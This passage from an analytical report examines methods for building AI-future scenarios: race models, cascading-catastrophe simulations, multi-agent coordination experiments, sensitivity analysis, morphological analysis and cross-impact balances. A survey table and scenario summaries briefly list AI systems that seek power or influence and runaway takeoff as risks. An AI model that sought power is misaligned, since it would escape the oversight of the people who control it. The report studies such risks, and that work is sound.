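The risk is lowest in every row when teams have no information, but moving from private to public information can raise or lower it. At an enmity of 0.5, publishing everyone's capability raises the risk from 19 to 23 per cent when µ is 2, but lowers it from 78 to 67 per cent when µ is 0.5. An official deciding whether AI companies should reveal their progress would need to know which of these races the companies are in.

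The effect of adding teams also reverses as µ rises. With private information and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 per cent when µ is 2, but lowers it from 3 to about 1 per cent when µ is 5. This is because only weak teams take risks under private information, and the best of five teams is rarely weak when capabilities vary widely.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck, so that a team with a lower score can still win. They found that public information is riskier than private information only when a small lead is nearly decisive. In other races, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the danger of teams learning they are close.

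The safety of the no-information case depends on teams not knowing even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption in 2013, arguing that researchers didn't know how hard AI would be to build. It is harder to defend now that companies routinely test their models and publish the scores.

The teams also choose only once, so they cannot agree on a slower pace and check that everyone keeps to it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose their speed over time. They found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because neither firm can tell whether the other is cheating. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. The claim that ignorance is safest is therefore fragile, but in these models the effect of information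 depends on the conditions of the race.

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that must decide whether to issue such a warning. In the model, defenders respond by reducing the risk of an accident, but a rival may speed up its research, which increases the risk.

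In Ding's model, rewarding a laboratory for warnings reduces risk only up to a limit, and only if the laboratory itself has little to lose from an accident. There is a range in which the rival speeds up after some warnings but not others. Within this range, doubling the laboratory's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. If the laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings still reduce the overall risk, because otherwise it would stay silent. An outside reward removes that guarantee. The result is theoretical, and Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning changed any competitor's plans.

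Ordinary people's responses can also defeat a policy. In a 1971 paper on social systems, Forrester used a computer model to study a cheap housing programme in a poor city district. In the model, the housing attracts more people who need jobs and occupies land that employers could have used. Incomes then fall until the district is no more attractive than anywhere else. Job programmes, training and federal aid also ranged from useless to harmful in the model.

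The result depends heavily on the assumption that people keep moving until every area is about equally attractive. If people moved less readily, the original residents would keep more of the benefit. Forrester acknowledges that such models do not come from statistical analysis of data over time. Critics have objected that his diagrams concealed political ideals. When the magazine Reason printed Forrester's *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)*, its editor warned readers that the results described the model and not necessarily the real world. Forrester's defence was that lawmakers already rely on mental models whose assumptions nobody can inspect. That argument is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it isn't evidence that cheap housing makes cities poorer.

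### Shocks that arrive together

Suppose a country's engineers can restore ten hospitals a week after a cyberattack. One attack disables eight hospitals and another disables seven. If the attacks come a month apart, every hospital reopens within a week. If they come in the same week, five are still closed at the end of it. For each attack, a one-step analysis lists no hospitals closed after a week, so it omits the shortage. A table of combinations could omit it too, because it ignores timing.

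*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024), a paper from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, looks for such a threshold on the scale of the world economy. It starts with five narratives that run to 2075: a technological boom that ends in collapse, a climate catastrophe, runaway AI, synthetic organisms that escape from laboratories, and a world war. The researchers chose 19 indicators, including GDP and trade, and extended their past trends to the same year. They then adjusted the growth rates to fit each narrative and combined the narratives in several ways.

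The paper reports that the world would recover within 25 years from even a deeply catastrophic single event. When several catastrophes arrive close together around 2050, the economy shows no visible recovery in that time. The paper calls this a path towards human extinction, although the model tracks economic decline and doesn't include deaths.

Both results depend largely on the model's assumptions. Those for single catastrophes are based on the Great Depression, with effects that last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years. In most cases, a shock only slows growth, so recovery within 25 years is close to inevitable. In the runaway AI narrative, there is no fall in GDP to recover from, because AI makes the economy grow faster.

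For combinations, the researchers switched from slower growth to negative growth in every group of indicators and allowed "minimal rebound" until 2075. They also multiplied the damage by 1.1 to 1.3 in the scenario where everything goes wrong. An economy that shrinks by 2 per cent a year for 25 years ends up about 40 per cent smaller, whatever caused the shrinking. We can't learn from the model whether several catastrophes would prevent a recovery, because the researchers assumed they would.

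The number of catastrophes needed for severe effects also depends on how they are assumed to interact. When the researchers assumed that two catastrophes together do twice the damage of one, severe effects began only after five to seven. The paper's summary says that three to five are enough with a modest interaction effect, and its conclusion says two or more. The researchers acknowledge that some of their results depend on the weight they gave to cascading effects.

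They also point to the fall of the Roman and Mayan civilisations, which historians attribute to several causes acting together. This makes the threshold more plausible, but a fair comparison would also include civilisations that suffered a drought, an epidemic and a war in the same generation and survived. A more informative model would represent what a recovery needs, such as working ports and governments able to borrow, and let each shock damage it. The lack of recovery would then be a result of the model, as the closed hospitals are in the small example.

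### Groups of AI agents

Researchers can test group behaviour directly by running the same AI agents alone and together. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) wrote 77 scenarios in which several people want different things from one shared resource. The scenarios cover four settings: researchers sharing an overnight budget for running AI jobs, programmers who want their changes merged before a deadline, patients who need urgent appointments at a full clinic, and people placing a group order or booking a trip.

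In some runs, one agent coordinated for everyone. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message each other. The researchers tested up to five models and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. They chose tasks that a single agent could do, so that a failure would point to poor coordination rather than a lack of skill.

Separate agents that could send messages did worse than the coordinator in every setting. With the shared budget, a coordinator running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30 per cent. Many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams also worked on different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole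 fall.

In the group orders and bookings, information often arrived too late. One user in each scenario made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94 per cent of the completed runs, somebody had sent this request to the agent that completed the order. But the agent had the message in view when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 per cent of those runs, depending on the model.

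A message channel helped agents in one experiment and hindered them in another. With the shared budget, giving Opus 5 agents the channel raised their score from 7 to 30 per cent. In the clinic, agents succeeded with 81 per cent of patients without the channel and only about 70 per cent with it. The clinic agents could also coordinate through shared patient notes, which may explain the difference, but the two settings differ in many other ways.

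Several agents can do better or worse than one, depending on the rules they work under. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information from relatives raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. This was better than the coordinator's 84.3 per cent, though only the team received the new instructions. Someone may have to try different rules to find out which ones help.

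Agents built on the same model can also fail by all making the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave 50 GPT agents a choice of two roads and a routing tip. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by being the only one to switch. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction but did not get stuck on one road. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes to the agents' 80.

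Testing agents one by one may not reveal this kind of failure. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide themselves between two services, and the best result needed at least six requests to one and two to the other. In some groups, all nine agents received the same random number, and in others, each agent received a different one. For two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both kinds of group, but the groups with different numbers did much better. If each agent picks the first service two thirds of the time, nine independent agents will send it about six requests, but nine agents that follow the same number could send it nine or none.

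Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that features of an agent population that cause trouble when a resource is scarce bring overload close to zero when it is plentiful. A forecast about the spread of AI agents therefore needs to include the supply of whatever they will compete for.

### The geometry of changing one thing at a time

Mathematical modelers have a general argument against one-step analysis, which they call changing *one factor at a time*. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) presents the argument geometrically.

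If a model has three uncertain inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, the possible combinations form a cube. Suppose the modeller's best guess is at the centre. Moving one input to its highest or lowest value, while the others stay at the best guess, leads to the middle of a face and never to a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. Every point reached by changing one input this way lies inside or on the sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about 52 per cent of the cube.

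With more inputs, the sphere's share of the space shrinks quickly. For k inputs, it is π^(k/2) / (2^k Γ(k/2 + 1)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is about 16 per cent with five inputs and 0.25 per cent with ten. The modeller covers even less than this, because they visit only a few lines through the centre of the sphere. The corners also get further away, and with ten inputs a corner is more than three times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is.

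For yes-or-no developments, counting combinations instead of measuring volume gives a similar result. A one-step analysis of ten developments covers about 1 per cent of the 1,024 possible combinations. It leaves out every combination in which two or more of the developments happen, however likely that is.

The geometric argument shows how much of the space a modeller leaves unvisited, but not how large the resulting error is. If the effects add up, the few visited points are enough to calculate the value at every corner. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, accept that changing one factor at a time is adequate for linear models, where each input has the same effect everywhere. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and could confirm that the model was linear in only about 7 per cent, yet around a third of the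 papers used this method.

The modellers had understandable reasons for changing one input at a time. If only one input changes, any change in the result must come from that input. Large simulations also crash more often when many inputs change at once, and testing every input honestly can produce a wider range of results than the model's funders want. A nonlinear model can also be close to additive over the range that matters, so the review doesn't show that a third of the papers reached wrong conclusions.

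### When a list is good enough

*Global sensitivity analysis* measures how close a model is to additive by varying all the inputs together. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) describes two measures for each input. Both are shares of the outcome's variance, its average squared distance from the mean. The *first-order index* is the share that fixing the input would remove on average. The *total index* also includes every interaction that involves the input. If the effects add up exactly, the two indices are equal for each input and the first-order indices sum to 1.

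In the invented example at the start of this report, the effects of AI agents and open-weight models are far from additive. If each development independently has an even chance of happening, the four values of the concentration index are equally likely, and their variance is about 130. Agents alone account for 11 per cent of that variance, open-weight models alone for 59 per cent, and the interaction for the remaining 30 per cent. The total index for agents, which includes the interaction, is 41 per cent. This is nearly four times their first-order index, so an analyst who looked only at first-order effects might decide that agents hardly matter.

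If the interaction had accounted for 2 per cent instead, a list of the two separate effects would have been enough. If ten developments had nearly additive effects, assessing the remaining combinations would mostly give the same results as adding the separate effects. Experts would probably make better use of their limited time by making the separate assessments more accurate.

The list by itself can't show whether the effects add up, so an analyst has to examine at least some combinations. Adding every pair of developments to the list takes 45 more assessments, which is manageable, but it would still miss a threshold that only three shocks together can cross. The analyst can then use the mechanisms to choose which larger combinations to examine, such as those in which several shocks draw on the same reserve.

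## How are millions of combinations built and cut down to a few?

Analysts usually use *morphological analysis* to list all the possible combinations and then discard most of them. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) traces the method to Fritz Zwicky, an astronomer who wanted to study every relationship within a problem, including in problems that can't be put into numbers. At least three groups have applied it to AI. They started with as few as 32 combinations or as many as 15 million, and each ended with four or five scenarios.

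Few of the discarded combinations were self-contradictory. Most are missing because somebody left a development out of the table, found a combination uninteresting or had no room for another story. A missing combination is therefore weak evidence that the future it describes can't happen.

### A table with eight combinations

The analyst starts by choosing the developments and defining the possible states of each. This small table describes AI in 2030.

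| Development | One state | The other state |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the best model | Same as today | Ten times as much |
| Methods and data | As good as today's | Ten times as efficient |
| Abilities of the best model | About the same as today | Far greater |

Taking one state from each row gives eight combinations. The analyst then compares each state with every state in the other rows, 12 pairs in all, and judges whether the two states in each pair could exist together. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, calls this step *cross-consistency assessment*. According to the handbook entry *Morphological Analysis*, the analyst judges only whether two states are consistent, not whether one causes the other. Other methods also score how strongly one state promotes or hinders another.

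Suppose the analyst decides that methods can't become ten times as efficient while the best model stays as it is. Deleting that pair removes two combinations and leaves six. Finally, the analyst chooses a few of the six to write up, usually ones that differ a lot from each other.

Checking pairs saves no work in the small table, which has more pairs than combinations, but it does save work in larger ones. Ten developments with three states each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs, and deleting one pair removes a ninth of the combinations. Ritchey adds that the check shows whether the analyst has defined the states clearly. It also lets the analyst hold one state fixed and see what remains possible elsewhere. In the small table, holding the more efficient methods fixed leaves only the far more capable model.

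That last inference could be wrong, because companies might use better methods to make the same model cheaper. Similarly, in one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, AI's abilities level off, but developers keep compressing the best models into small versions that run on phones. An analyst who had deleted the pair would have missed this scenario.

The pair check also leaves in a combination that should be removed, in which computing power, methods and data are the same as today but the best model is far more capable. This is impossible if nothing else can improve a model. Yet each pair of states is possible. The model could improve on the same computing power if the methods got better, or with the same methods or data if computing power grew, and computing power, methods and data could all stay the same if the model did too. The contradiction appears only when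 somebody looks at all four states together.

### Two axes and four boxes

A common alternative is to pick the two most important uncertainties, take two possible outcomes for each, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. Wack's team at Shell began this way. A group can do it in an afternoon without software, and four scenarios are easy to remember.

The drawback is that everything else has to stay fixed or follow from the two axes. If the axes in the small example were computing power and methods, each writer would have to decide how capable the best model was. Most would probably make it more capable wherever the methods improved, without noticing they had made a choice. The boxes also depend heavily on the choice of axes. Nine uncertainties make 36 possible pairs, and a government prepared for the four boxes of one pair may be unprepared for those of another.

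### Fifteen million combinations and four scenarios

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) built a far larger table, with 14 developments. Six concern the technology, including how fast it improves and how widely it spreads. Three concern competition and the main kinds of risk, and five concern control, including international governance and who builds the first advanced system.

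Kilian and colleagues say that the 14 developments have 47 possible states in total, but their multiplication uses 46. Four developments have four states each and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. Their table of ratings also has 46 entries. The number of combinations is correct for 46 states, and a 47th state would raise it to at least 18.9 million.

They then surveyed people at AI companies, universities, think tanks and defence and intelligence organisations, as well as members of online AI safety forums. They received 79 responses about how likely each state was and 42 about its impact on society and security. Some participants found the impact questions hard to answer with confidence. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher impact rating generally means more danger or disruption.

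| State | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, from human level to superintelligence within days | 88 | 45 |
| Arms race between countries | 86 | 67 |
| AI systems that seek power or influence | 84 | 65 |
| Advanced AI within 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 59 | 66 |
| Advanced AI after more than 40 years | 34 | 43 |
| First developed in Asia, Russia or the Middle East | 66 | 54 |
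| First developed in the United States, Europe or a close ally | 20 | 78 |
| First developed by an individual | 56 | 31 |
| Slow takeoff | 20 | 33 |
| Cooperation between companies and countries | 13 | 37 |

The respondents rated each state separately, so their likelihood ratings are not probabilities and are best read as a rough ranking. The three arrival times barely overlap, so their probabilities should add up to about 100 per cent, but the ratings add up to 151.

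Some participants worried that the developments depended on one another. Kilian and colleagues told them to rate each state independently, because the dependence would be accounted for later. But the researchers scored each pair of states by averaging the two separate ratings, which doesn't properly account for dependence. The table below applies their rule to the impact of two developments.

| | Cooperation (13) | Arms race (86) |
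|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff (20) | 16.5 | 53 |
| Fast takeoff (88) | 50.5 | 87 |

Replacing a slow takeoff with a fast one adds 34 points in both columns. The interaction effect is 87 − 50.5 − 53 + 16.5 = 0, and it would be zero for any other four states too, because averaging can't produce an interaction. The respondents may have thought that an arms race makes a fast takeoff much more dangerous, since nobody would stop to check the systems. They may also have thought that a fast takeoff would be over before cooperation could help. The survey had no question that could record either opinion.

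Averaging is even less suitable for likelihoods. First development in the West scored 78 and first development by an individual scored 31, so the pair scores 54.5. But an individual in the West can't be more likely to build the first advanced AI than an individual anywhere.

Kilian and colleagues did look for dependence in another way, by calculating correlations between the ratings. For example, ratings for a fast takeoff were strongly negatively correlated with ratings for advanced AI taking more than 40 years to arrive. This is a useful sign that the answers were consistent, but it doesn't show how dangerous anyone thought two states would be in combination.

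Finally, the researchers sorted the pairs into groups with *k-means clustering*, an algorithm that puts items with similar scores together. They report 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones. But 46 states make only 1,035 distinct pairs, even counting pairs of rival states such as slow and fast takeoff, so the total must include duplicates. Their only example of a deleted pair is a state paired with itself, so readers can't tell which real contradictions they removed, if any.

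The user of the algorithm chooses the number of groups, and the researchers settled on four. These became the scenarios, with each state going to the group where it scored highest:

- In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward and advanced AI is more than 40 years away.
- In *Accelerating Change*, a few technology companies become more powerful than states.
- In *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, general abilities arise from many interacting AI agents.
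- In *Emergence*, a fast takeoff happens outside the West during an arms race.

The groups run from the lowest scores to the highest, so states can end up in the same scenario because their scores are similar, whether or not they belong together. For *Emergence*, respondents thought advanced AI was most likely to appear first in the West, but they gave development in Asia a much higher impact. That is probably why development in Asia ended up in the same scenario as the fast takeoff and the arms race, even though nobody had said that a fast takeoff was more likely there.

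The calculation also doesn't use the 15 million combinations. Each scored pair fixes two of the 14 developments and leaves the other 12 open. The survey is a reasonable record of what worried this group in 2022, but the four scenarios contain almost no evidence about what happens when developments combine.

The shortcut had a practical reason, since the table has 981 pairs of states from different developments, too many for any volunteer to rate. But if each of the 79 respondents had rated a different set of 25 pairs, every pair could have had about two ratings. That is too few for a precise estimate, but enough to find some of the pairs that people consider much worse than their parts.

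### Scenarios chosen by vote

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes a more careful procedure on a much smaller table. The team worked quickly in 2023 to have material ready for the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November. It grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five and gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team calls these outcomes "unrealistically binary" but needed them to keep the table small. It then compared every outcome with every other to cut the combinations to 13.

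A few judgements can have a large effect in such a table. One forbidden pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, and four forbidden pairs can leave exactly 13. The method chapter doesn't list the 19 deleted combinations or the reasons for deleting them. Judging all 32 combinations directly would have taken fewer judgements than checking the table's 40 pairs, and would also have caught contradictions that involve three states.

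Experts then voted for the five scenarios they found most diverse and interesting. This is a sensible way to choose test cases, but a pattern across the five may come from the selection. The Government Office for Science left out largely benign futures because it wanted scenarios that would test policies. None of the five scores above 3 on its five-point scale for global cooperation. Yet it found that the scenarios consistently show problems to be harder to manage without global action. That may well be true, but the set has no scenario with strong cooperation for comparison.

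For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science separated the loss of jobs from the adoption of AI, which added a sixth uncertainty. It gives these scores, from 1 to 5, to its five scenarios:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
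| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The office says it used the same method as before, but its method chapter describes a review of the old uncertainties, new evidence, expert workshops and peer review, with no new deletion or vote. An annex matches four of the five scenarios to predecessors from 2023. The team seems to have revised the old scenarios instead of searching all 15,625 combinations that its five-point scales allow.

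Some of the revisions are clear improvements. The new Augmented Growth scenario gives officials a future with strong cooperation, which the earlier set lacked. Transformation Economy is based on a 2023 scenario in which AI disrupted the workforce even though adoption scored only 3. The team raised adoption to 5, since many firms would have to adopt AI before so many people lost their jobs. A pair check could not have caught this mismatch in 2023, because jobs and adoption then shared a row.

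Other combinations disappeared, including that of Unpredictable Advanced AI, a 2023 scenario that scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and 2 for use. Its most advanced models were available to almost anyone, but relatively few people and businesses used them. The Government Office for Science merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped. Both cover dangerous AI, but in Take-Off the American government and companies control access to the best systems, and adoption is high. Officials can therefore no longer use the set to test a policy against extremely capable open models. None of the five scenarios now combines high capability with low adoption either, although the office concedes that the two could coexist, for example if laws or public distrust hold organisations back.

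Both editions leave out any new British government policy so that officials can add their own and see what changes. The Government Office for Science admits that it is implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. This omission does less harm than the others because readers are supposed to fill it in themselves.

### Four rules from the Centre for Future Generations

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations published in July 2025. The Centre also published an unusually open account of how it arrived at them. It started with 25 developments that could change important decisions about AI, and reduced them to nine with yes-or-no answers. If all 25 are treated as yes-or-no, this first cut reduced the number of combinations from 33.6 million to 512, by far the largest reduction in the process.

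The centre wanted its nine developments to be as independent of each other as possible, so it dropped those that mainly act through others, such as a public backlash or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and those that mainly follow from others, such as job losses. The British team, by contrast, included effects on jobs. Its scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score and similar adoption, but AI mostly helps workers in one and mostly replaces them in the other. If the British team is right that both are possible, job losses do not simply follow from what AI can do.

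A development dropped from the analysis can still appear in a story. One of the centre's endings, for example, includes an invasion of Taiwan. But the writer chooses when the invasion happens, and the story doesn't show the same world without it.

The Centre for Future Generations then looked for pairs and triplets to delete, and gives four examples.

| Deleted combination | Reason given |
|---|---|
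| One developer a year ahead, a narrow American lead over China, no international agreement | The two leads contradict each other |
| An arms race between the United States and China, no automated AI research | Governments would not see AI as urgent enough |
| No automated AI research, no reliable way to align very capable AI | Misalignment matters less if AI is less capable |
| Powerful open-weight models, no large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policy |

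These four rules cut the 512 combinations to 210. Only the rule about the two leads relies on a contradiction, and there is none under the centre's own definitions. The centre defines a narrow American lead as the best American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, but when it explains the deletion, it describes the lead as at least a year. Under the original definition, all three states can hold if the developer a year ahead of everyone is Chinese, because the best American developer is then behind. The rule therefore deletes a future in which China takes a clear lead and there is no agreement. The Government Office for Science, by contrast, thinks that slower progress could make China more likely to overtake the United States by 2040.

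The rule about the arms race is a judgement of plausibility, and other experts have judged differently. In the British Open Frontier scenario, an official test case, AI progress slows and AI research is not fully automated. Yet the world still splits into American and Chinese spheres, and state cyberattacks drive escalation. This is close to the combination the rule excludes as unrealistic, but not identical, because the centre defines an arms race by huge government projects on both sides.

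The centre says it dropped the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but to concentrate on the cases that matter most for policy. This seems to me the wrong choice for anyone deciding whether to restrict open models, because they need to compare a future in which people misuse the models with one in which defences hold. One of the centre's endings shows open models spreading without disaster, but in that ending companies release only older or smaller models.

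To reduce the remaining combinations to about ten, the Centre for Future Generations grouped those with similar stories. For each group, its staff asked whether changing one development would matter to a decision-maker. For example, they asked whether open-weight models would make a real difference in a future where AI research is automated, America is barely ahead and no treaty exists. If a change would not matter, that variation did not get its own story. The centre acknowledges that it lost some nuances this way.

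Outside reviewers brought back one of the lost possibilities. The centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some of its 20 experts thought the rivals might instead act cautiously and stay divided for years. The scenario now has an ending for each outcome. Such review works best when reviewers can see what the authors removed, because experts who read only the finished stories have to think of the missing ones themselves.

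### How many scenarios can a reader use?

Scenario builders have a good reason to discard so many combinations, since policymakers won't read 210 stories. The Centre for Future Generations set a limit of ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming them. It had chosen morphological analysis so that it could use more than two axes, yet it introduces the finished scenarios to readers with just two.

Convergence Analysis argues for scenario planning because most strategies work only in some futures. This suggests that two combinations need separate scenarios only if different strategies work best in them. That test is better than asking whether the combinations sound different, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to try out specific policies in each combination before deciding which to delete.

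Readers have time for only a few stories, but a team that publishes five scenarios can still attach a list of the combinations it deleted, marking each as impossible, unlikely, unimportant or left out for lack of space. An official who cares about a deleted combination could then put it back. The four published rules come close to such a list, and readers can spot the missing Chinese lead only because those rules were published.

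Users make further cuts. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 British scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and kept three of the five, according to the Government Office for Science. The choice was understandable because the department wanted to know how the health system would deploy advanced AI, but it removed both scenarios in which progress slows. A plan to run clinics with fewer staff would then never be tested against a future in which AI still needs people to step in.

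## How can the influence of one development on another be modelled?

Morphological analysis does not show whether one state would make another more likely. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised *cross-impact analysis* in 1966 to address this question. It first appeared in a game called *Future*, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion.

In early versions of the method, experts give each event a probability and judge how much the event, if it happened, would raise or lower the probability of every other event. A computer picks an event, determines at random whether it happens, adjusts the other probabilities and moves on to the next event. After many runs, the analyst can see how often each event happens when the events influence one another.

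An expert's probabilities can contradict each other. Suppose an expert sees a 40 per cent chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance of an international limit on computing power. She also thinks that an accident would raise the chance of a limit to 90 per cent. The chance of a limit without an accident must then be about 23 per cent, because 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 0.5. If she puts that chance at 40 per cent, which sounds reasonable, her answers imply a 60 per cent chance of a limit overall, not the 50 per cent she gave. Ten events have 90 such influences between them, and hardly anyone can keep that many estimates consistent.

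Some later methods keep the probabilities and use a computer to adjust them until they are consistent with one another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, dropped the probabilities.

### Scores instead of probabilities

In *cross-impact balances*, which Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, experts score how strongly each state of one development promotes or hinders each state of another. The scale usually runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), and 0 means no direct influence. The scores don't have to obey the laws of probability, so experts can't contradict themselves by breaking those laws, but the method also can't calculate how likely any outcome is.

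To test a combination, the analyst takes one state of one development and adds up the scores it receives from the chosen states of all the other developments. If zᵢ is the chosen state of development i, and C is the score for the influence of one state on another, the sum for state l of development j is

θ(j, l) = Σ C(zᵢ → l), over every development i except j

The analyst repeats this for every state of every development. A combination is *consistent* if each chosen state has the highest sum among the states of its own development, with ties allowed. The rest of the combination then doesn't push any development towards a different state.

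### A worked example

The invented matrix below has three developments with two states each. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| | Progress fast | Progress slow | Regulation tight | Regulation loose | Trust high | Trust low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI progress fast** | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **AI progress slow** | | | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Regulation tight** | −2 | +2 | | | +2 | −2 |
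| **Regulation loose** | +2 | −2 | | | −2 | +2 |
| **Public trust high** | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| **Public trust low** | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | | |

The scores reflect the assumption that fast progress makes governments afraid of falling behind, so they loosen the rules, while slow progress gives them time to agree on strict ones. Strict rules slow progress and reassure the public. A trusting public asks for fewer rules and buys more AI products, which speeds up progress.

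The combination of fast progress, loose regulation and low trust is consistent because each state has a higher sum than its alternative. Fast progress receives +2 from loose regulation and −1 from low trust, for a sum of +1, while slow progress has a sum of −1. Loose regulation receives +2 from fast progress and −1 from low trust, for a sum of +1, compared with −1 for tight regulation. Low trust receives +1 from fast progress and +2 from loose regulation, for a sum of +3, compared with −3 for high trust.

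In this matrix, the two states of a development always have opposite sums, so the chosen state has the higher sum whenever its sum is positive. The next table gives the sums of the chosen states for all eight combinations.

| Progress | Regulation | Trust | Sum for progress | Sum for regulation | Sum for trust | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Tight | High | −1 | −3 | +1 | No |
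| Fast | Tight | Low | −3 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Fast | Loose | High | +3 | +3 | −3 | No |
| Fast | Loose | Low | +1 | +1 | +3 | **Yes** |
| Slow | Tight | High | +1 | +1 | +3 | **Yes** |
| Slow | Tight | Low | +3 | +3 | −3 | No |
| Slow | Loose | High | −3 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Slow | Loose | Low | −1 | −3 | +1 | No |

Of the two remaining combinations, one has fast, lightly regulated AI progress and low public trust, and the other has slow, closely regulated progress and high trust. A list of single consequences would include "high trust speeds up AI progress", which is the effect the matrix gives for trust alone. Yet in these combinations, high trust occurs only with slow progress, because regulation has a stronger influence on both trust and progress. This makes the result counterintuitive in the narrow sense used in this report.

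The consistent combinations are exact opposites because the scores are symmetrical. If every development has two states and swapping the two labels for every development leaves the scores unchanged, the opposite of any consistent combination is also consistent. An analyst who finds two opposite futures in such a matrix should therefore not read much into the contrast.

### Updating until something settles

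The analyst can use the same sums to work out how an inconsistent combination would change, by moving every development to its highest-scoring state, recalculating the sums and repeating. If progress is slow, regulation tight and trust low, trust becomes high and the combination is then stable. Fast progress with loose regulation and high trust also becomes stable once trust becomes low.

The remaining four combinations never settle. Fast progress with tight regulation and low trust turns into slow progress with loose regulation and high trust, which then turns back into the first. The other two combinations join this cycle after one step. One possible story is that each boom provokes a crackdown, and each crackdown leads to a relaxed period that allows the next boom.

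But the cycle exists only because all three developments change at once. It disappears if only one development changes at each step, the one with the largest gap between its current sum and its best available sum. Starting from fast progress, tight regulation and low trust, progress slows down first, then trust rises, and the world settles into slow progress, tight regulation and high trust. Starting from slow progress, loose regulation and high trust, progress speeds up, then trust falls, and the world settles into fast progress, loose regulation and low trust. Neither rule is realistic, since a parliament may need years to pass a law while a scandal can destroy trust in a week, so an analyst should try both rules before believing in a cycle.

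Like the pair check in morphological analysis, scoring saves work only in larger tables. This example needs 24 scores for eight combinations, but fifteen developments with three states each need only 1,890 scores for 14,348,907 combinations.

### The gap in the climate scenarios

The best evidence for the method comes from scenarios that others had already written. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios, which six modelling teams had developed from four storylines. The panel described all 40 as equally valid and gave no probabilities.

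Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balances to test the four storylines and to rank a very large number of other combinations. The storylines varied widely in consistency. The official set also under-represented highly carbon-intensive development, with only one fossil-intensive group of scenarios.

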